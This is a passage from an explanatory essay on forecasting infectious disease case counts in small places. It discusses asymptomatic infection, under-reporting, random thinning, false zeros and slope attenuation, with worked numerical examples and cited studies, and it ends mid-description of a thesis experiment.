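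The simulator's default settings are a concern for small places, though, because they discard outbreaks that die out almost immediately and keep only those with at least ten infections, or five if the disease is already established in the population. Most real outbreaks that start with one infected person die out when R is only slightly above 1, so a model trained only on the default simulations might predict too often that small clusters will grow. Users can lower the threshold, and forecasters for small counties have good reason to do so.

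### When the borrowed pattern is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that borrowed data can make a forecast follow the pattern of other places when the local epidemic is different. A remote county may have its waves later than the cities that supplied most of the data, or its residents may have fewer contacts. Its reported rate may also differ simply because a different share of its infections is reported.

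In the influenza study, pretraining on COVID-19 deaths increased the average error of another transformer, iTransformer, from 0.471 to 0.490, although the same data had helped PatchTST. COVID-19 waves depended on new variants and restrictions, whereas influenza usually follows the seasons, so some of what a model learns from one may not apply to the other.

Local data can correct a wrong starting point. Partial pooling does this automatically, but slowly in small places, which depend most on borrowed data. Suppose the true rate of reported cases in both the county and the city of the worked example is 100 per 100,000 a week, five times the shared rate. If reported cases match that rate, the city's estimate reaches 96 after one week, while the county's reaches only 43 after four weeks and 87 after a year.

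A better reply is that models that learn from examples don't need places to have the same rates or timing. Their input includes the county's own recent counts, and they use other places only to learn how recent counts relate to future ones. Forecasts for Cyprus improved with data from poorly correlated countries, which supports this. The reply is weaker where the county's recent counts are nearly all zero, because the forecast then depends almost entirely on what usually followed a run of zeros elsewhere.

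Training a model only on a county's ten years of zero reported cases also assumes, in effect, that the future will be like those ten years. Outbreaks elsewhere are an imperfect guide to the county's first one, but the county's own record has no outbreaks for the model to learn from.

Forecasters can measure how well patterns transfer by leaving whole regions out of the training data. In the influenza study, PatchTST's squared error one week ahead was 0.166 for regions left out of training, compared with 0.127 when it had trained on earlier data from the same regions. Four weeks ahead, the errors were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.72. The two tests used different weeks and regions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on a region's own data helped mainly with forecasts one week ahead. The study covered only ten regions, each containing several states, so it can't show whether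 the same is true of small counties.

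## What asymptomatic infection does to case counts

A model that borrows data from other regions treats a reported case in one place as equivalent to a reported case in another. This is only partly true, because the share of infections that are reported varies. One reason is that some infected people never feel ill and so have little reason to get tested. A forecast of reported cases can still be accurate, even when the count omits nine infections in ten.

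### Infection without symptoms

People with asymptomatic infections never develop symptoms, so they are usually counted only if contact tracing or routine screening finds them. Presymptomatic people have no symptoms yet but will develop them, so they may still become reported cases, though not until some days after they could first infect others.

Researchers can tell asymptomatic from presymptomatic infections only by following people over time. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues, 2022) reviews 130 COVID-19 studies that did this. When researchers check for symptoms only once, they often report that 80% or more of infections are asymptomatic, because they include people who fall ill later. Even with follow-up, the results varied too much for the reviewers to give an overall average. The middle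 half of the studies found shares between 14% and 50%, and a new study in a similar setting could plausibly find anything from 2% to 90%. In the 46 studies that traced contacts or investigated outbreaks, the average was 19%.

The asymptomatic proportion is no clearer for the Omicron variant. In *The Asymptomatic Proportion of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Infections in Households*, Shi, Marcato and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that tested household members whether or not they felt ill and recorded symptoms more than once. They found only three, in which 0 of 6, 3 of 45 and 11 of 23 infected household members remained without symptoms.

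*SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* used a deliberately simple model to estimate that at least half of all transmission came from people who had no symptoms when they passed on the virus. That figure includes both asymptomatic people, who never develop symptoms, and presymptomatic people, who develop them later. Presymptomatic people contributed more in the modelling studies that Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues reviewed.

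Polio has a much higher asymptomatic share, about 70% of infections in children, according to *Chapter 18* of a CDC handbook on vaccine-preventable diseases (Estivariz, Link-Gelles and Shimabukuro, 2021). Another 24% or so cause a mild illness with a low fever and a sore throat, which passes within a week and has no symptoms that point to polio. Fewer than 1% of infected children become paralysed, so a country that counts only paralysis has more than 100 childhood infections for each childhood case it counts, even if it finds every paralysed child. In 2005, several unvaccinated children in Minnesota turned out to have asymptomatic infections with a poliovirus descended from the oral vaccine. Its genetic changes suggested that it had circulated somewhere, undetected, for at least two years.

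With influenza, mild illness probably causes more missed infections than asymptomatic infection does. *Incidence of Influenza Virus Infection among Wroclaw's Healthcare Workers* cites two reviews that put the asymptomatic share of laboratory-confirmed infections at 19% and 16%. Most other infected people have only mild symptoms, and many of them never see a doctor.

Some people continue to shed typhoid bacteria long after they are infected, as Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, did in the early 20th century. *Gallbladder carriage generates genetic variation and genome degradation in Salmonella Typhi* defines chronic carriage as shedding for more than a year and estimates that 2–5% of typhoid patients in endemic regions become chronic carriers. Chronic carriage may be rarer in some places. *Salmonella Typhi Stool Shedding by Patients With Enteric Fever* followed 332 patients in a city where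 typhoid is endemic and found none still shedding after a year. A carrier may have been reported as a case years earlier or may never have been ill. According to *Revisiting Persistent Salmonella Infection and the Carrier State*, a quarter of carriers show no evidence of an acute infection. Carriers can start an outbreak in a place with no recent cases, and a forecaster could not predict it from recent counts.

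Testing more people for malaria does not always solve the problem, because some infected people have too few parasites in their blood to see under a microscope. *Global patterns of submicroscopic Plasmodium falciparum malaria infection* reports that these people can still contribute to transmission. In a survey in western Kenya, *Hyper-prevalence of submicroscopic Plasmodium falciparum infections in a rural area* found 166 infections with a genetic test, and microscopy had missed 112 of them. Among 334 outpatients in Ghana without malaria symptoms, *Submicroscopic Plasmodium falciparum Carriage and Molecular Markers of Antimalarial Drug Resistance* found 117 infections, of which microscopy missed 54.

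### How symptoms and testing combine

Asymptomatic infection is one cause of under-ascertainment, and its effect depends on who gets tested. Let s be the share of infections that produce symptoms, and let pₛ and pₐ be the chances that a symptomatic and an asymptomatic infection become reported cases. The ascertainment fraction is then

ρ = s × pₛ + (1 − s) × pₐ

Suppose 60% of infections produce symptoms. In a place with plenty of testing, pₛ might be 0.5 and pₐ 0.05, which makes ρ 0.32. Where tests are scarce, pₛ might be 0.2 and pₐ 0.01, which makes ρ 0.124. On average, 1,000 infections would then produce 320 reported cases in the first place and 124 in the second.

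| Infections | Plenty of testing | Scarce testing |
|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic, reported | 300 | 120 |
| Asymptomatic, reported | 20 | 4 |
| Symptomatic, missed | 300 | 480 |
| Asymptomatic, missed | 380 | 396 |

The disease is the same in both places, but one reports more than twice as many cases as the other. If every infection produced symptoms and the chances of reporting stayed the same, ρ would be 0.5 in one place and 0.2 in the other. The difference in testing therefore affects the counts more in this example than asymptomatic infection does. Where tests are scarce, most of the people the count misses have symptoms.

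This was probably also true in Toronto in the spring of 2020. The average estimates from Desta and colleagues are that the official count missed 942 of every 1,000 infections, and that only 166 of the missed infections were asymptomatic. That split is based on how many reported cases had symptoms, which is a poor guide to how many infections did. In the example, 40% of infections are asymptomatic, but only 6% of reported cases are where testing is plentiful, and 3% where it is scarce.

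Since asymptomatic people are harder to find, a change in s changes ρ even if testing policy stays the same. Vaccination or earlier infection might lower s by protecting people from symptoms better than from infection. If s fell from 60% to 40% in the place with plenty of testing, ρ would fall from 0.32 to 0.23, and reported cases would drop by 28% for the same number of infections. Infections might even spread faster. *Intermediate levels of asymptomatic transmission can lead to the highest epidemic fatalities* shows in a model that this kind of immunity can speed up an epidemic and raise its peak, because people who don't know they are infected may mix more with others.

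### Why a constant fraction does no harm

There is a strong argument that missed infections don't matter to a forecast of reported cases if the fraction of infections reported, ρ, stays constant. If infections grow from 1,000 to 1,200 to 1,440 a week and ρ is 0.2, reported cases grow from 200 to 240 to 288, and both series grow by 20% a week. If ρ is 0.5, the counts are 500, 600 and 720, which is also 20% growth. Under-ascertainment then changes the size of the counts but not their growth rate, so a data-driven model that learns how past cases relate to future cases doesn't need to know ρ.

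The same argument applies to estimates of R. *Monitoring the spread of COVID-19 by estimating reproduction numbers over time* (2020) estimates R by dividing new cases by a weighted sum of earlier ones. A constant ρ multiplies both the top and bottom of that fraction, so it cancels. *Modeling the Heterogeneity in COVID-19's Reproductive Number* (2020) makes the same point and adds that ρ only has to be roughly constant over the short period used for the estimate. Unreported infections distort estimates of the risk of death far more. If 10 people die, the risk is 5% among 200 reported cases but 1% among 1,000 infections.

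*Integrated Detection and Prediction of Influenza Activity for Real-Time Surveillance* shows that case counts alone can't determine how many people are infected. If infections grow as exp(a + bt) and each infected person visits a clinic with probability p, the expected number of visits is exp(a + ln p + bt). Because p shifts the level of the curve without changing the growth rate b, the same number of visits could come from many infections with a low p or few infections with a high one.

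Epidemics don't grow exponentially for ever, because people who have been infected usually become immune, at least for a time. Srivastava and Prasanna (2020), in *Data-driven Identification of Number of Unreported Cases for COVID-19*, worked out when this makes ρ matter. In the simplest version of their model,

new reported cases = (1 − C/(ρN)) × β × recent reported cases

where C is the total number of cases reported so far, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. C/ρ is the total number of infections, so the bracket is the share of people who are still susceptible. Early in an epidemic the bracket is close to 1 whatever the value of ρ, and so ρ has almost no effect on the trend in reported cases.

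They also proved a limit on the error. If a modeller ignores under-ascertainment and sets ρ to 1, the fitted β is too low by a proportion of at most

C(1 − ρ) / (ρ(N − C))

In a city of 1,000,000 people where the true ρ (the fraction of infections that are reported) is 0.1, unreported infections amount to 0.9% of the population when the city has reported 1,000 cases and 18% when it has reported 20,000.

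Srivastava and Prasanna illustrated this by simulating an epidemic in a population of a million, with a true ρ of 0.1. They gave the model the correct transmission rates and made forecasts assuming a ρ of 1, 0.1 or 0.05. The forecasts were similar early on but differed widely from the peak onwards.

The proof assumes that ρ and the transmission rates stay constant. It also concerns expected counts, so it leaves out the random loss of infections from very small counts.

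### When ascertainment changes

Suppose the city has a steady 1,000 infections a week, but new testing sites raise ρ from 0.10 to 0.15 over four weeks. Reported cases rise from 100 to 150 a week, so the epidemic appears to grow by about 11% a week even though infections are constant. *Monitoring the spread of COVID-19 by estimating reproduction numbers over time* warns that changes in testing look exactly like real changes in infections. Conversely, if infections grow by half while ρ falls by a third, reported cases stay flat and hide the growth.

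A model that extrapolates the apparent growth will forecast 225 weekly cases in another four weeks. If ρ stays at 0.15, the city will report only 150, and the forecast will be 50% too high. But if testing continues to expand at the same pace, the forecast will be correct, even though the model treats the effect of more testing as growth in infections. A forecast of reported cases can therefore be accurate when ρ varies, as long as it varies predictably.

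Regular patterns are the easiest to learn. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers in Singapore made live forecasts from the number of patients with influenza-like illness at general practices. They had not anticipated how much consultations varied by day of the week, which worsened their predictions, especially from Sunday to Monday (*Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness*). They first gave weekends a separate reporting rate and later gave every day its own, which fitted the data much better.

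Unusual changes in behaviour are harder to predict, but forecasters can sometimes measure them. *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts* (Moss, Zarebski and colleagues, 2019) used Flutracking, a weekly online survey in Australia, to estimate the chance that a person with influenza-like illness would see a doctor and have a sample taken. In three of the four states studied, that chance was markedly higher in 2017, a severe influenza season, than in earlier seasons. The researchers used the 2014–2016 seasons to decide how strongly their forecasting model should respond to the survey, then adjusted ρ accordingly.

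The adjustment would have improved the 2017 forecasts for Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney. The actual forecasts issued up to the end of July predicted peaks of about the usual size in early August, and experts at the time agreed. The adjusted forecasts would have warned of later and larger peaks. In Sydney, the adjustment made little difference in 2014–2016, when the survey showed no clear change in behaviour, which suggests that the improvement in 2017 came from the change in testing.

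In Perth, however, the adjustment made the forecasts worse. The survey showed little change in Western Australia, and Perth's data came only from the public laboratory. Between 40% and 60% of the cases were hospital patients, a much higher share than in the other cities. People ill enough for hospital usually seek care whatever the news reports, so ρ is less likely to change for them. A correction that works for one set of counts can therefore harm forecasts of another, even for the same disease and year.

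### A good fit to the past and a poor forecast

A changing ρ can be hard to notice because a model that wrongly assumes ρ is constant may still fit past data well. *The tale of two assumptions* (2025) demonstrates this for influenza in Alberta, Canada, in the three seasons from 2016 to 2019. The researchers built a compartmental model with several age groups and ran it with either a constant ρ or one that changed during the season. Both versions accurately fitted the cases from entire past seasons, but their forecasts differed significantly when they were given only part of a season. The version with a changing ρ accurately predicted the time of the peak four weeks ahead.

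A likely explanation is that doctors test more as the season begins. Suppose infections and ρ, the share of infections reported, both grow by 10% a week in the autumn. Reported cases then grow by 21% a week, and a model with a constant ρ attributes all of that growth to transmission. After the season, forecasters can adjust the model's transmission rate and number of susceptible people until its curve matches the whole wave. Four weeks before the peak, they have only the rising part, in which the increase in ρ exaggerates the growth in infections.

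The Alberta results show that the assumption about ρ can matter a great deal to a compartmental model, but they are weaker evidence about data-driven models. If testing increases in much the same way every winter, a model trained on many winters of reported cases can learn the combined effect of infection and testing without separating the two. A model trained on only one or two seasons could not learn this reliably, and no model could learn it from counts alone if testing changed differently each year. The University of Alberta's Information Research Lab, which published live forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV throughout the 2025–26 season, still listed health-seeking behaviour among the forecasts' main uncertainties.

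### When hidden immunity slows the spread

Suppose the city has reported cases in 2% of its residents and ρ has been 0.1 throughout. Ignoring reinfections, about 20% of residents have been infected. If they are immune and people mix evenly, each infected person now infects 20% fewer people than at the start. If R was 1.2 at the start, it is now 0.96, and the epidemic is shrinking. A modeller who assumed that every infection had been reported would calculate an R of 1.18 and forecast further growth.

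Recent case counts would soon correct that mistake by showing that growth had stopped. Hidden immunity therefore causes the largest errors in forecasts that rely on old estimates of R or extend several months ahead. It matters less in forecasts for the usual one to four weeks. If the city has 1,000 infections a week, only 0.4% of its residents are infected in four weeks, which barely changes R. In a very large wave that infects 3% of residents a week, 12% are infected in four weeks, and even a four-week forecast needs to allow for their immunity.

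Data-driven models can have a form of the same problem when they learn from several regions. If immunity ends a wave once 20% of people have been infected, a region with a ρ of 0.1 will have reported cases in 2% of its population by then, and a region with a ρ of 0.3 will have reported 6%. A model trained on the first region to predict when waves end would predict the second region's peak far too early. During the COVID-19 pandemic, waves also ended because people changed their behaviour or governments imposed restrictions, so the total number of reported cases was never a reliable sign of an approaching peak.

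### When asymptomatic people transmit for longer

Even if ρ is constant and few people are immune, asymptomatic infection can distort estimates of R. The growth rate of an epidemic depends on how many people each infected person infects and how quickly. If each person takes longer to infect others, R must be higher to produce the same growth. Asymptomatic people may spread the disease over a longer period because they don't know to stay at home.

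Park and colleagues (2020) found that if asymptomatic people transmit over a longer period, a modeller who ignores this will underestimate R from an epidemic's early growth rate. Harris, Park and colleagues (2023) built on this result by modelling COVID-19 outbreaks in which people without symptoms spread the virus more slowly. In one of their simulations, 40% of infections are asymptomatic and everyone takes three days on average to become infectious. The infectious period averages five days with symptoms and eight days without. Asymptomatic and symptomatic people infect the same number of others in total, and infections grow exponentially at a rate of 0.14 per day.

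For an infectious period of T days, a latent period of 3 days and a growth rate r, this kind of model gives R = (1 + 3r)(1 + rT). A modeller who assumes that T is five days for everyone obtains an R of 2.41. Allowing for the longer asymptomatic period means averaging 1/R over the two groups:

1/R = 0.6/[(1 + 3r)(1 + 5r)] + 0.4/[(1 + 3r)(1 + 8r)]

This gives an R of 2.62, so the simpler estimate is about 8% too low.

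The error is smaller if asymptomatic people infect fewer others. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues found that contacts of asymptomatic people became infected about a third as often as contacts of people with symptoms, although the estimate is imprecise and rests on only eight studies. If asymptomatic people caused a third as many infections in total, R would be about 2.5, and the simpler estimate would be less than 4% too low. The evidence is mixed, however, and Shi and colleagues cite studies that found similar amounts of virus in people with and without symptoms.

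*Visualizing the invisible* gives an idea of how much the infectious period could matter if modellers knew the rate of transmission between people but not how long asymptomatic people remain infectious. In its model,

R = β × CₐCₛ / (νₛCₐ + νₐCₛ)

where Cₐ and Cₛ are the two infectious periods and νₐ and νₛ are the asymptomatic and symptomatic shares. If 40% of infections are asymptomatic, R is 29% lower when the asymptomatic period is half the symptomatic one than when the periods are equal, and 25% higher when it is twice as long.

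A model with the right growth rate can forecast next week's cases correctly even if its estimate of R is wrong. The error matters more when a forecaster uses R to predict the effect of a restriction or the point at which immunity will end the epidemic. In the simplest models, an epidemic begins to shrink when a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is 59% for an R of 2.41 and 62% for an R of 2.62.

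Differences in how quickly people transmit the infection can also change ρ during an epidemic, even if testing stays the same. Harris and colleagues show that people who transmit slowly cause a larger share of new infections when an epidemic is declining than when it is growing. If asymptomatic people transmit more slowly and the people they infect are also more likely to be asymptomatic, the asymptomatic share of new infections rises during the decline. But the effect on the count appears to be small. In one of their scenarios, half of the infections caused by asymptomatic people are asymptomatic, compared with a quarter of those caused by symptomatic people. With the infectious periods above, the asymptomatic share would be about 32% during the initial growth and 35% when infections were halving every two weeks. With plenty of testing, as in the earlier example, ρ would fall by about 4%,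 far less than the changes that new testing policies caused in 2020.

### Forecasting cases and forecasting infections

A model can forecast reported cases well and still be badly wrong about infections. The model in the table assumes that cases will grow over the next four weeks as they did over the last four. It estimates infections by assuming that ρ is 0.10. In each row, the city had 1,000 weekly infections four weeks ago.

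| What happens | Cases forecast | Cases reported | Infections forecast | Actual infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections grow by half every four weeks, ρ is 0.10 | 225 | 225 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Infections grow by half every four weeks, ρ is 0.20 | 450 | 450 | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| Infections are flat, ρ rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.225 | 225 | 225 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| Infections are flat, ρ rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and stays there | 225 | 150 | 2,250 | 1,000 |

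The model forecasts cases correctly in the first three rows but infections only in the first. An evaluation against reported cases, like the US forecast hub's, would still give it a perfect score in the second and third rows.

The same difference appears in research on real epidemics. The two versions of the Alberta model fitted the reported cases equally well but gave significantly different numbers of infections per detected case. *Incorporating Health Seeking Behaviour in a Deterministic Model for Influenza*, a talk by Varughese on similar work in Alberta, also reports comparable fits but different numbers of people infected over a season. *Inferring the spread of COVID-19* (2020) compared a constant and a changing ρ for New York and Tennessee. The changing version showed ρ rising in both states. The constant version tended to give a lower ρ, particularly in New York, and so implied more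 infections for the same number of reported cases.

Which failure matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. A laboratory planning for next month's tests needs to know how many people will come forward and test positive, so a correct case forecast is enough. A health department that wants to know whether a new restriction has reduced transmission needs to know about infections. In the third row of the table, cases more than double in eight weeks while infections do not rise, so a department looking only at cases would conclude that the restriction had failed.

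## Do missed infections compound the small-data problem?

Low counts and missed infections can each make a forecast worse. Many small places have both, and there is a plausible argument that together they do more damage there than in large places:

1. Small places have few infections.
2. Only a fraction of those infections become reported cases.
3. Infections go unreported partly at random, which makes small counts even noisier.
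4. A model that learns from noisier counts forecasts less well.
5. Small places also report a smaller or less stable fraction of their infections.

Small places tend to have few infections, and health departments miss many of those. But population is only a rough guide to the number of infections. If 2% of people in a county of 5,000 catch the disease in a week, the county has 100 infections. A city of 1,000,000 has only 50 in a quiet week with a rate of 5 per 100,000. Large cities can therefore have the same small-data problem at the start and end of a wave.

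### What random loss does to a count

Suppose weekly infections follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and each infection is reported independently with probability ρ. Under this random loss, called thinning, reported cases also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean ρμ. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the noise relative to the mean is 1/√μ for infections and 1/√(ρμ) for reported cases. Random loss therefore multiplies the relative noise by 1/√ρ, which is about 2.2 when ρ is 0.2.

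| Infections a week | Noise in infections | Noise in reported cases (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 32% |
| 50,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

The same multiplier matters more in the small place. Suppose infections rise by 20% in a week. In the large place, reported cases rise from 10,000 to 12,000, which is more than 13 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts. In the small place, they rise from 10 to 12, which is less than half a standard deviation. With complete reporting, the small place's count would have risen from 50 to 60, or about one standard deviation. Random loss therefore cuts an already weak signal by more than half.

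Under these assumptions, 50 infections with a ρ of 0.2 produce exactly as noisy a count as 10 infections with complete reporting, so under-reporting affects the noise in the same way as having fewer infections. Better modelling can't remove this noise from a forecast of reported cases, because next week's count will also miss infections at random.

Asymptomatic infection accounts for only part of the loss, and scarce testing has a larger effect. In the earlier example, where 60% of infections produce symptoms, ρ is 0.32 with plentiful testing. It would be 0.5 if every infection produced symptoms, so asymptomatic infection makes the count 25% noisier. Where tests are scarce, asymptomatic infection lowers ρ from 0.2 to 0.124 and makes the count 27% noisier. Moving from plentiful to scarce testing lowers ρ from 0.32 to 0.124 and makes the count 61% noisier.

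The factor 1/√ρ overstates the increase in noise when infections cluster. For any distribution of infections, missing each one independently at random adds (1 − ρ)/(ρμ) to the relative variance. If 50 people are infected, R is 1 and k is 0.1, superspreading already gives the next generation a relative noise of 47%. Missing four in five infections raises this to 55%, a much smaller increase than the one from 14% to 32% without superspreading. But reports can also cluster. If the infections came in households of four, and each household was counted either in full or not at all, the noise would be 73%.

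Ogi-Gittins, Steyn and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number*, tested how random under-reporting affects estimates of R. They simulated 1,000 small outbreaks, each starting from one case and lasting 11 weeks, and thinned each one using nine reporting probabilities (ρ) from 0.1 to 0.9. Their 95% intervals contained the true R only 75% of the time when they divided the reported counts by ρ, but 94% of the time when they modelled the under-reporting as random. The average error of the central estimates was similar (27% and 26%, respectively), so ignoring the randomness mainly made the intervals too narrow.

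In a second test, based on the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the intervals for R were on average 3.46 times as wide when ρ was 0.1 as when it was 0.9. The 1/√ρ rule predicts a factor of 3, so it is a reasonable approximation here. Both tests assumed that the forecaster knew ρ. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues also discarded weeks in which the data barely narrowed the range of possible values of R, so their results are a poor guide to the very smallest counts.

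### False zeros

When infections go unreported at random, a small outbreak can be missing from the record altogether. If each infection has a probability ρ of 0.2 of being reported, ten infections produce no reported case 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If ρ is 0.06, roughly Toronto's value in the spring of 2020, they produce none 54% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one reported case, a county needs 14 infections when ρ is 0.2 and 49 when it is 0.06. A city with 1,000 infections a week would almost never report zero cases at either value.

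False zeros are a particular problem for models that learn from examples. Some training weeks with zero reported cases had no infections and no cases afterwards, while others had, say, ten uncounted infections and cases soon afterwards. The input is the same for both, so the model can at best learn an average of the two outcomes. Many outbreaks in the training data also seem to start from nothing, although infections came before the first reported case. If each infection is counted independently with probability ρ, the first reported case is on average the fifth infection when ρ is 0.2 and about the 17th when ρ is 0.06.

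A run of zeros is stronger evidence than a single zero. If there were ten infections in each of two weeks, both weeks would have zero reported cases about 1% of the time when ρ is 0.2 and 29% of the time when ρ is 0.06. A model that uses the previous 12 weeks of data could learn how much weight to give a run of zeros, but only from a record with enough outbreaks.

### Why past cases predict future cases less well

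Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, worked out what random loss does to one of the simplest forecasting models. It assumes that

expected infections this week = ν + φ × infections last week

where φ is the average number of new infections that each of last week's infections causes, and ν is the number that come from elsewhere. Each infection then enters the count with probability ρ. If a modeller fits the same equation to the reported counts as if they were complete, the estimate of φ is too low.

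The reason is that the fitted slope is the covariance between successive counts divided by their variance. Let infections have mean μ and variance σ². Losses in one week are independent of losses in the next, so thinning multiplies the covariance by ρ². But it changes the variance from σ² to ρ²σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)μ, and the second term is extra noise from the random loss. Dividing one by the other gives

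fitted slope = φ × ρσ² / (ρσ² + (1 − ρ)μ)

The slope shrinks as ρ falls, which statisticians call attenuation. Suppose φ is 0.8. In this model σ² equals μ/(1 − φ²), so the fitted slope is 0.59 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.33 when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.2, the modeller would conclude that two thirds of cases came from elsewhere, although the true share is a fifth. Dividing the counts by the correct ρ before fitting doesn't change the slope, because it multiplies the covariance and the variance by the same amount.

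Slater and Bebeziqi found the same pattern in reports of rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in children, from the small German state of Saarland. They estimated that 27% of cases were reported, with a plausible range of 21% to 36%. When they fitted a model that ignored under-reporting, φ was substantially lower and the model attributed more cases to sources outside the state.

A large population alone does not prevent attenuation. In this model, μ and σ² both grow in proportion to the population, so the slope is 0.33 in both the city and the county. Attenuation fades only if the variance grows faster than the mean, as it does when infections across the population rise and fall together in waves. Suppose that seasons, new variants and restrictions make the expected number of infections vary with a standard deviation of half its average and a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the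 next. If actual infections follow a Poisson distribution around the expected number, the fitted slopes are as follows.

| Average infections a week | All reported | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the county) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 (the city) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Missing four in five infections makes almost no difference in the city. In the county, chance alone reduces the slope to 0.44, and missing those infections at random reduces it further, to 0.16. Real epidemics come in waves, so the table is probably more realistic than the version in which size makes no difference.

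A low slope can be correct. A model that forecasts reported cases should give last week's count little weight if it is a poor guide to this week's, and 0.16 is the best weight for the county in this example. It is a mistake to interpret that slope as a reproduction number. The forecast itself is worse because the counts contain less information. In the version without waves, where φ is 0.8, last week's count explains 64% of the variance in this week's if every infection is reported, but 11% if ρ is 0.2. Even the best weighted combination of all earlier weeks explains only about 15%, and a model would have to learn those weights from the county's short record.

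*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that forecasting alone can't close the gap between reported data and the underlying epidemic, and that models should represent infection and reporting separately. The method Slater and Bebeziqi propose does this, but they expect it to be inaccurate for series that average fewer than about five cases, where attenuation tends to be most severe.

### Hidden infections when an outbreak could still die out

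Two counties that each report 10 cases can have equally noisy counts but very different prospects if one has 10 infections and the other has 50. Missed infections matter most when only a handful of people are infected, because the chance of a major outbreak, 1 − (1/R)^I, depends on the total number of people infected, I, including those not reported. At an R of 1.5, the chance is 33% with one infected person and 80% with four. A health department that knows of one case, but not whether three more people are infected, can't tell which of these risks it faces.

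The same uncertainty matters little in a larger outbreak. With 20 infected people, the chance of a major outbreak is already above 99.9%, so 60 more would hardly change it. This contrast is the clearest example of how missed infections and small numbers make each other worse.

Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, measured the problem in simulated Ebola outbreaks in a population of 1,000, with an R of about 1.34. They stopped each outbreak at the fourth death and calculated the true chance of a major outbreak from the actual number of infected people. They then estimated that chance using only what a perfect surveillance system could observe, which was the exact time each person fell ill, died or recovered. They therefore had complete records of everyone with symptoms, whereas Craft and colleagues predicted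 rabies outbreaks from the times of deaths alone. They also knew exactly how the disease spread.

The estimates were still ambiguous. When the estimated chance was between 50% and 60%, the true chance could be anywhere from 23% to 83%, and it was at one of those extremes in 13% of these outbreaks. In one outbreak, where the records were compatible with anything from one to six infected people, the estimated chance was 55% and the true chance was 78%.

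The hidden people in these simulations were presymptomatic and fell ill after 3.35 days on average, so they would have appeared in later records. People with asymptomatic infections never appear in such records, which should make the ambiguity worse, although Thompson and colleagues did not test this. They found that predictions were less accurate when people could infect others before falling ill, and more accurate when the incubation period was very short. Testing people without symptoms also improved accuracy, but random testing had to cover a large part of the population.

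A related paper, *Interventions targeting non-symptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks*, includes transmission by people without symptoms in its calculation of outbreak risk. A health department can also use its model to help decide how to divide surveillance between people with and without symptoms.

Asymptomatic infection might also matter more when there are few cases if it caused a larger share of transmission then. Harris and colleagues showed that this happens during a decline if asymptomatic people transmit more slowly than people with symptoms. In the earlier example, in which 40% of infections are asymptomatic and those infections last longer, asymptomatic people cause about 35% of new infections while the epidemic grows by 14% a day and 45% while it halves every two weeks. If people with symptoms infect four times as many others as asymptomatic people do, the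 share rises from 12% to 17%.

However, this effect depends on how fast infections are falling, not on how few there are. The asymptomatic share stays at 40% in a county with a steady five infections a week and in a city with a steady 1,000. If asymptomatic people recover faster than people with symptoms, the effect reverses and their share is larger while the epidemic grows. The finding supports looking for hidden infections at the end of a wave, as Harris and colleagues suggest, but it is little evidence that small places have a special problem.

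### Whether small places miss more infections

Poorer countries miss a larger share of infections. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* cites estimates that countries worldwide detected 6.9% of COVID-19 infections, while high-income countries detected 44.6%. The share reported can also change quickly. *Is Nigeria really on top of COVID-19?* estimates that the reported share of symptomatic infections in Nigeria varied between 10% and 50% within the first two months of the outbreak.

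The evidence on small places is weaker. In Spain, the estimated share of infections detected ranged from 29.3% in the Canary Islands to 61.9% in La Rioja. La Rioja, with about 320,000 people, is the least populous of Spain's 17 autonomous communities, while the Canary Islands have more than two million people. A small region can therefore have a high ρ, though La Rioja is still far larger than the county of 5,000.

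Abrar and colleagues cite research showing that rural areas of the United States tested less and that Latino communities there had less access to tests. They suggest this could help explain differences in forecast accuracy. Their results only partly fit that explanation. Forecast errors per head were higher outside large metropolitan areas and in counties with larger Hispanic populations, but lower in counties with larger Black or Asian populations. The regressions also included no measure of testing.

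Abrar and colleagues describe the difference for Hispanic populations as a 21.6% higher error for every additional percentage point of Hispanic residents. That would make the error more than 10,000 times as large in a county that is half Hispanic as in one with no Hispanic residents, so the figure more plausibly compares an entirely Hispanic county with an entirely White one.

If small places do have a lower ρ, their case counts are even noisier. Lowering ρ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the relative noise in the county's count, which is based on five infections a week, from 100% to 141%. The same change raises the city's from 7% to 10%.

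If ρ instead varies at random from week to week, with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, the noise in the city's count triples from 7% to 21%, while the noise in the county's count rises only from 100% to 102%. The same variation in ρ therefore harms forecasts more in large places, where there is little other noise.

Reporting might well be less stable in a small county, where a single clinic may do all the testing. But if that clinic closed at random one week in ten, the noise in the county's count would rise only to about 111%. For a small place, a consistently low ρ is worse than a fluctuating one.

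### An experiment with artificial under-reporting

In an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *Amplification of Demographic Bias in Epidemiological Forecasting*, Cai (2025) tried to test the link between under-reporting and forecast error directly. Cai reduced COVID-19 case counts from Georgia's 159 counties as if some infections among people aged 65 and over had gone unreported, so counties with more older residents lost a larger share of their cases. Cai then trained three models on the reduced counts: ARIMA, a graph neural network called Cola-GNN, and SIR-NN, a hybrid of a neural network and a compartmental model.

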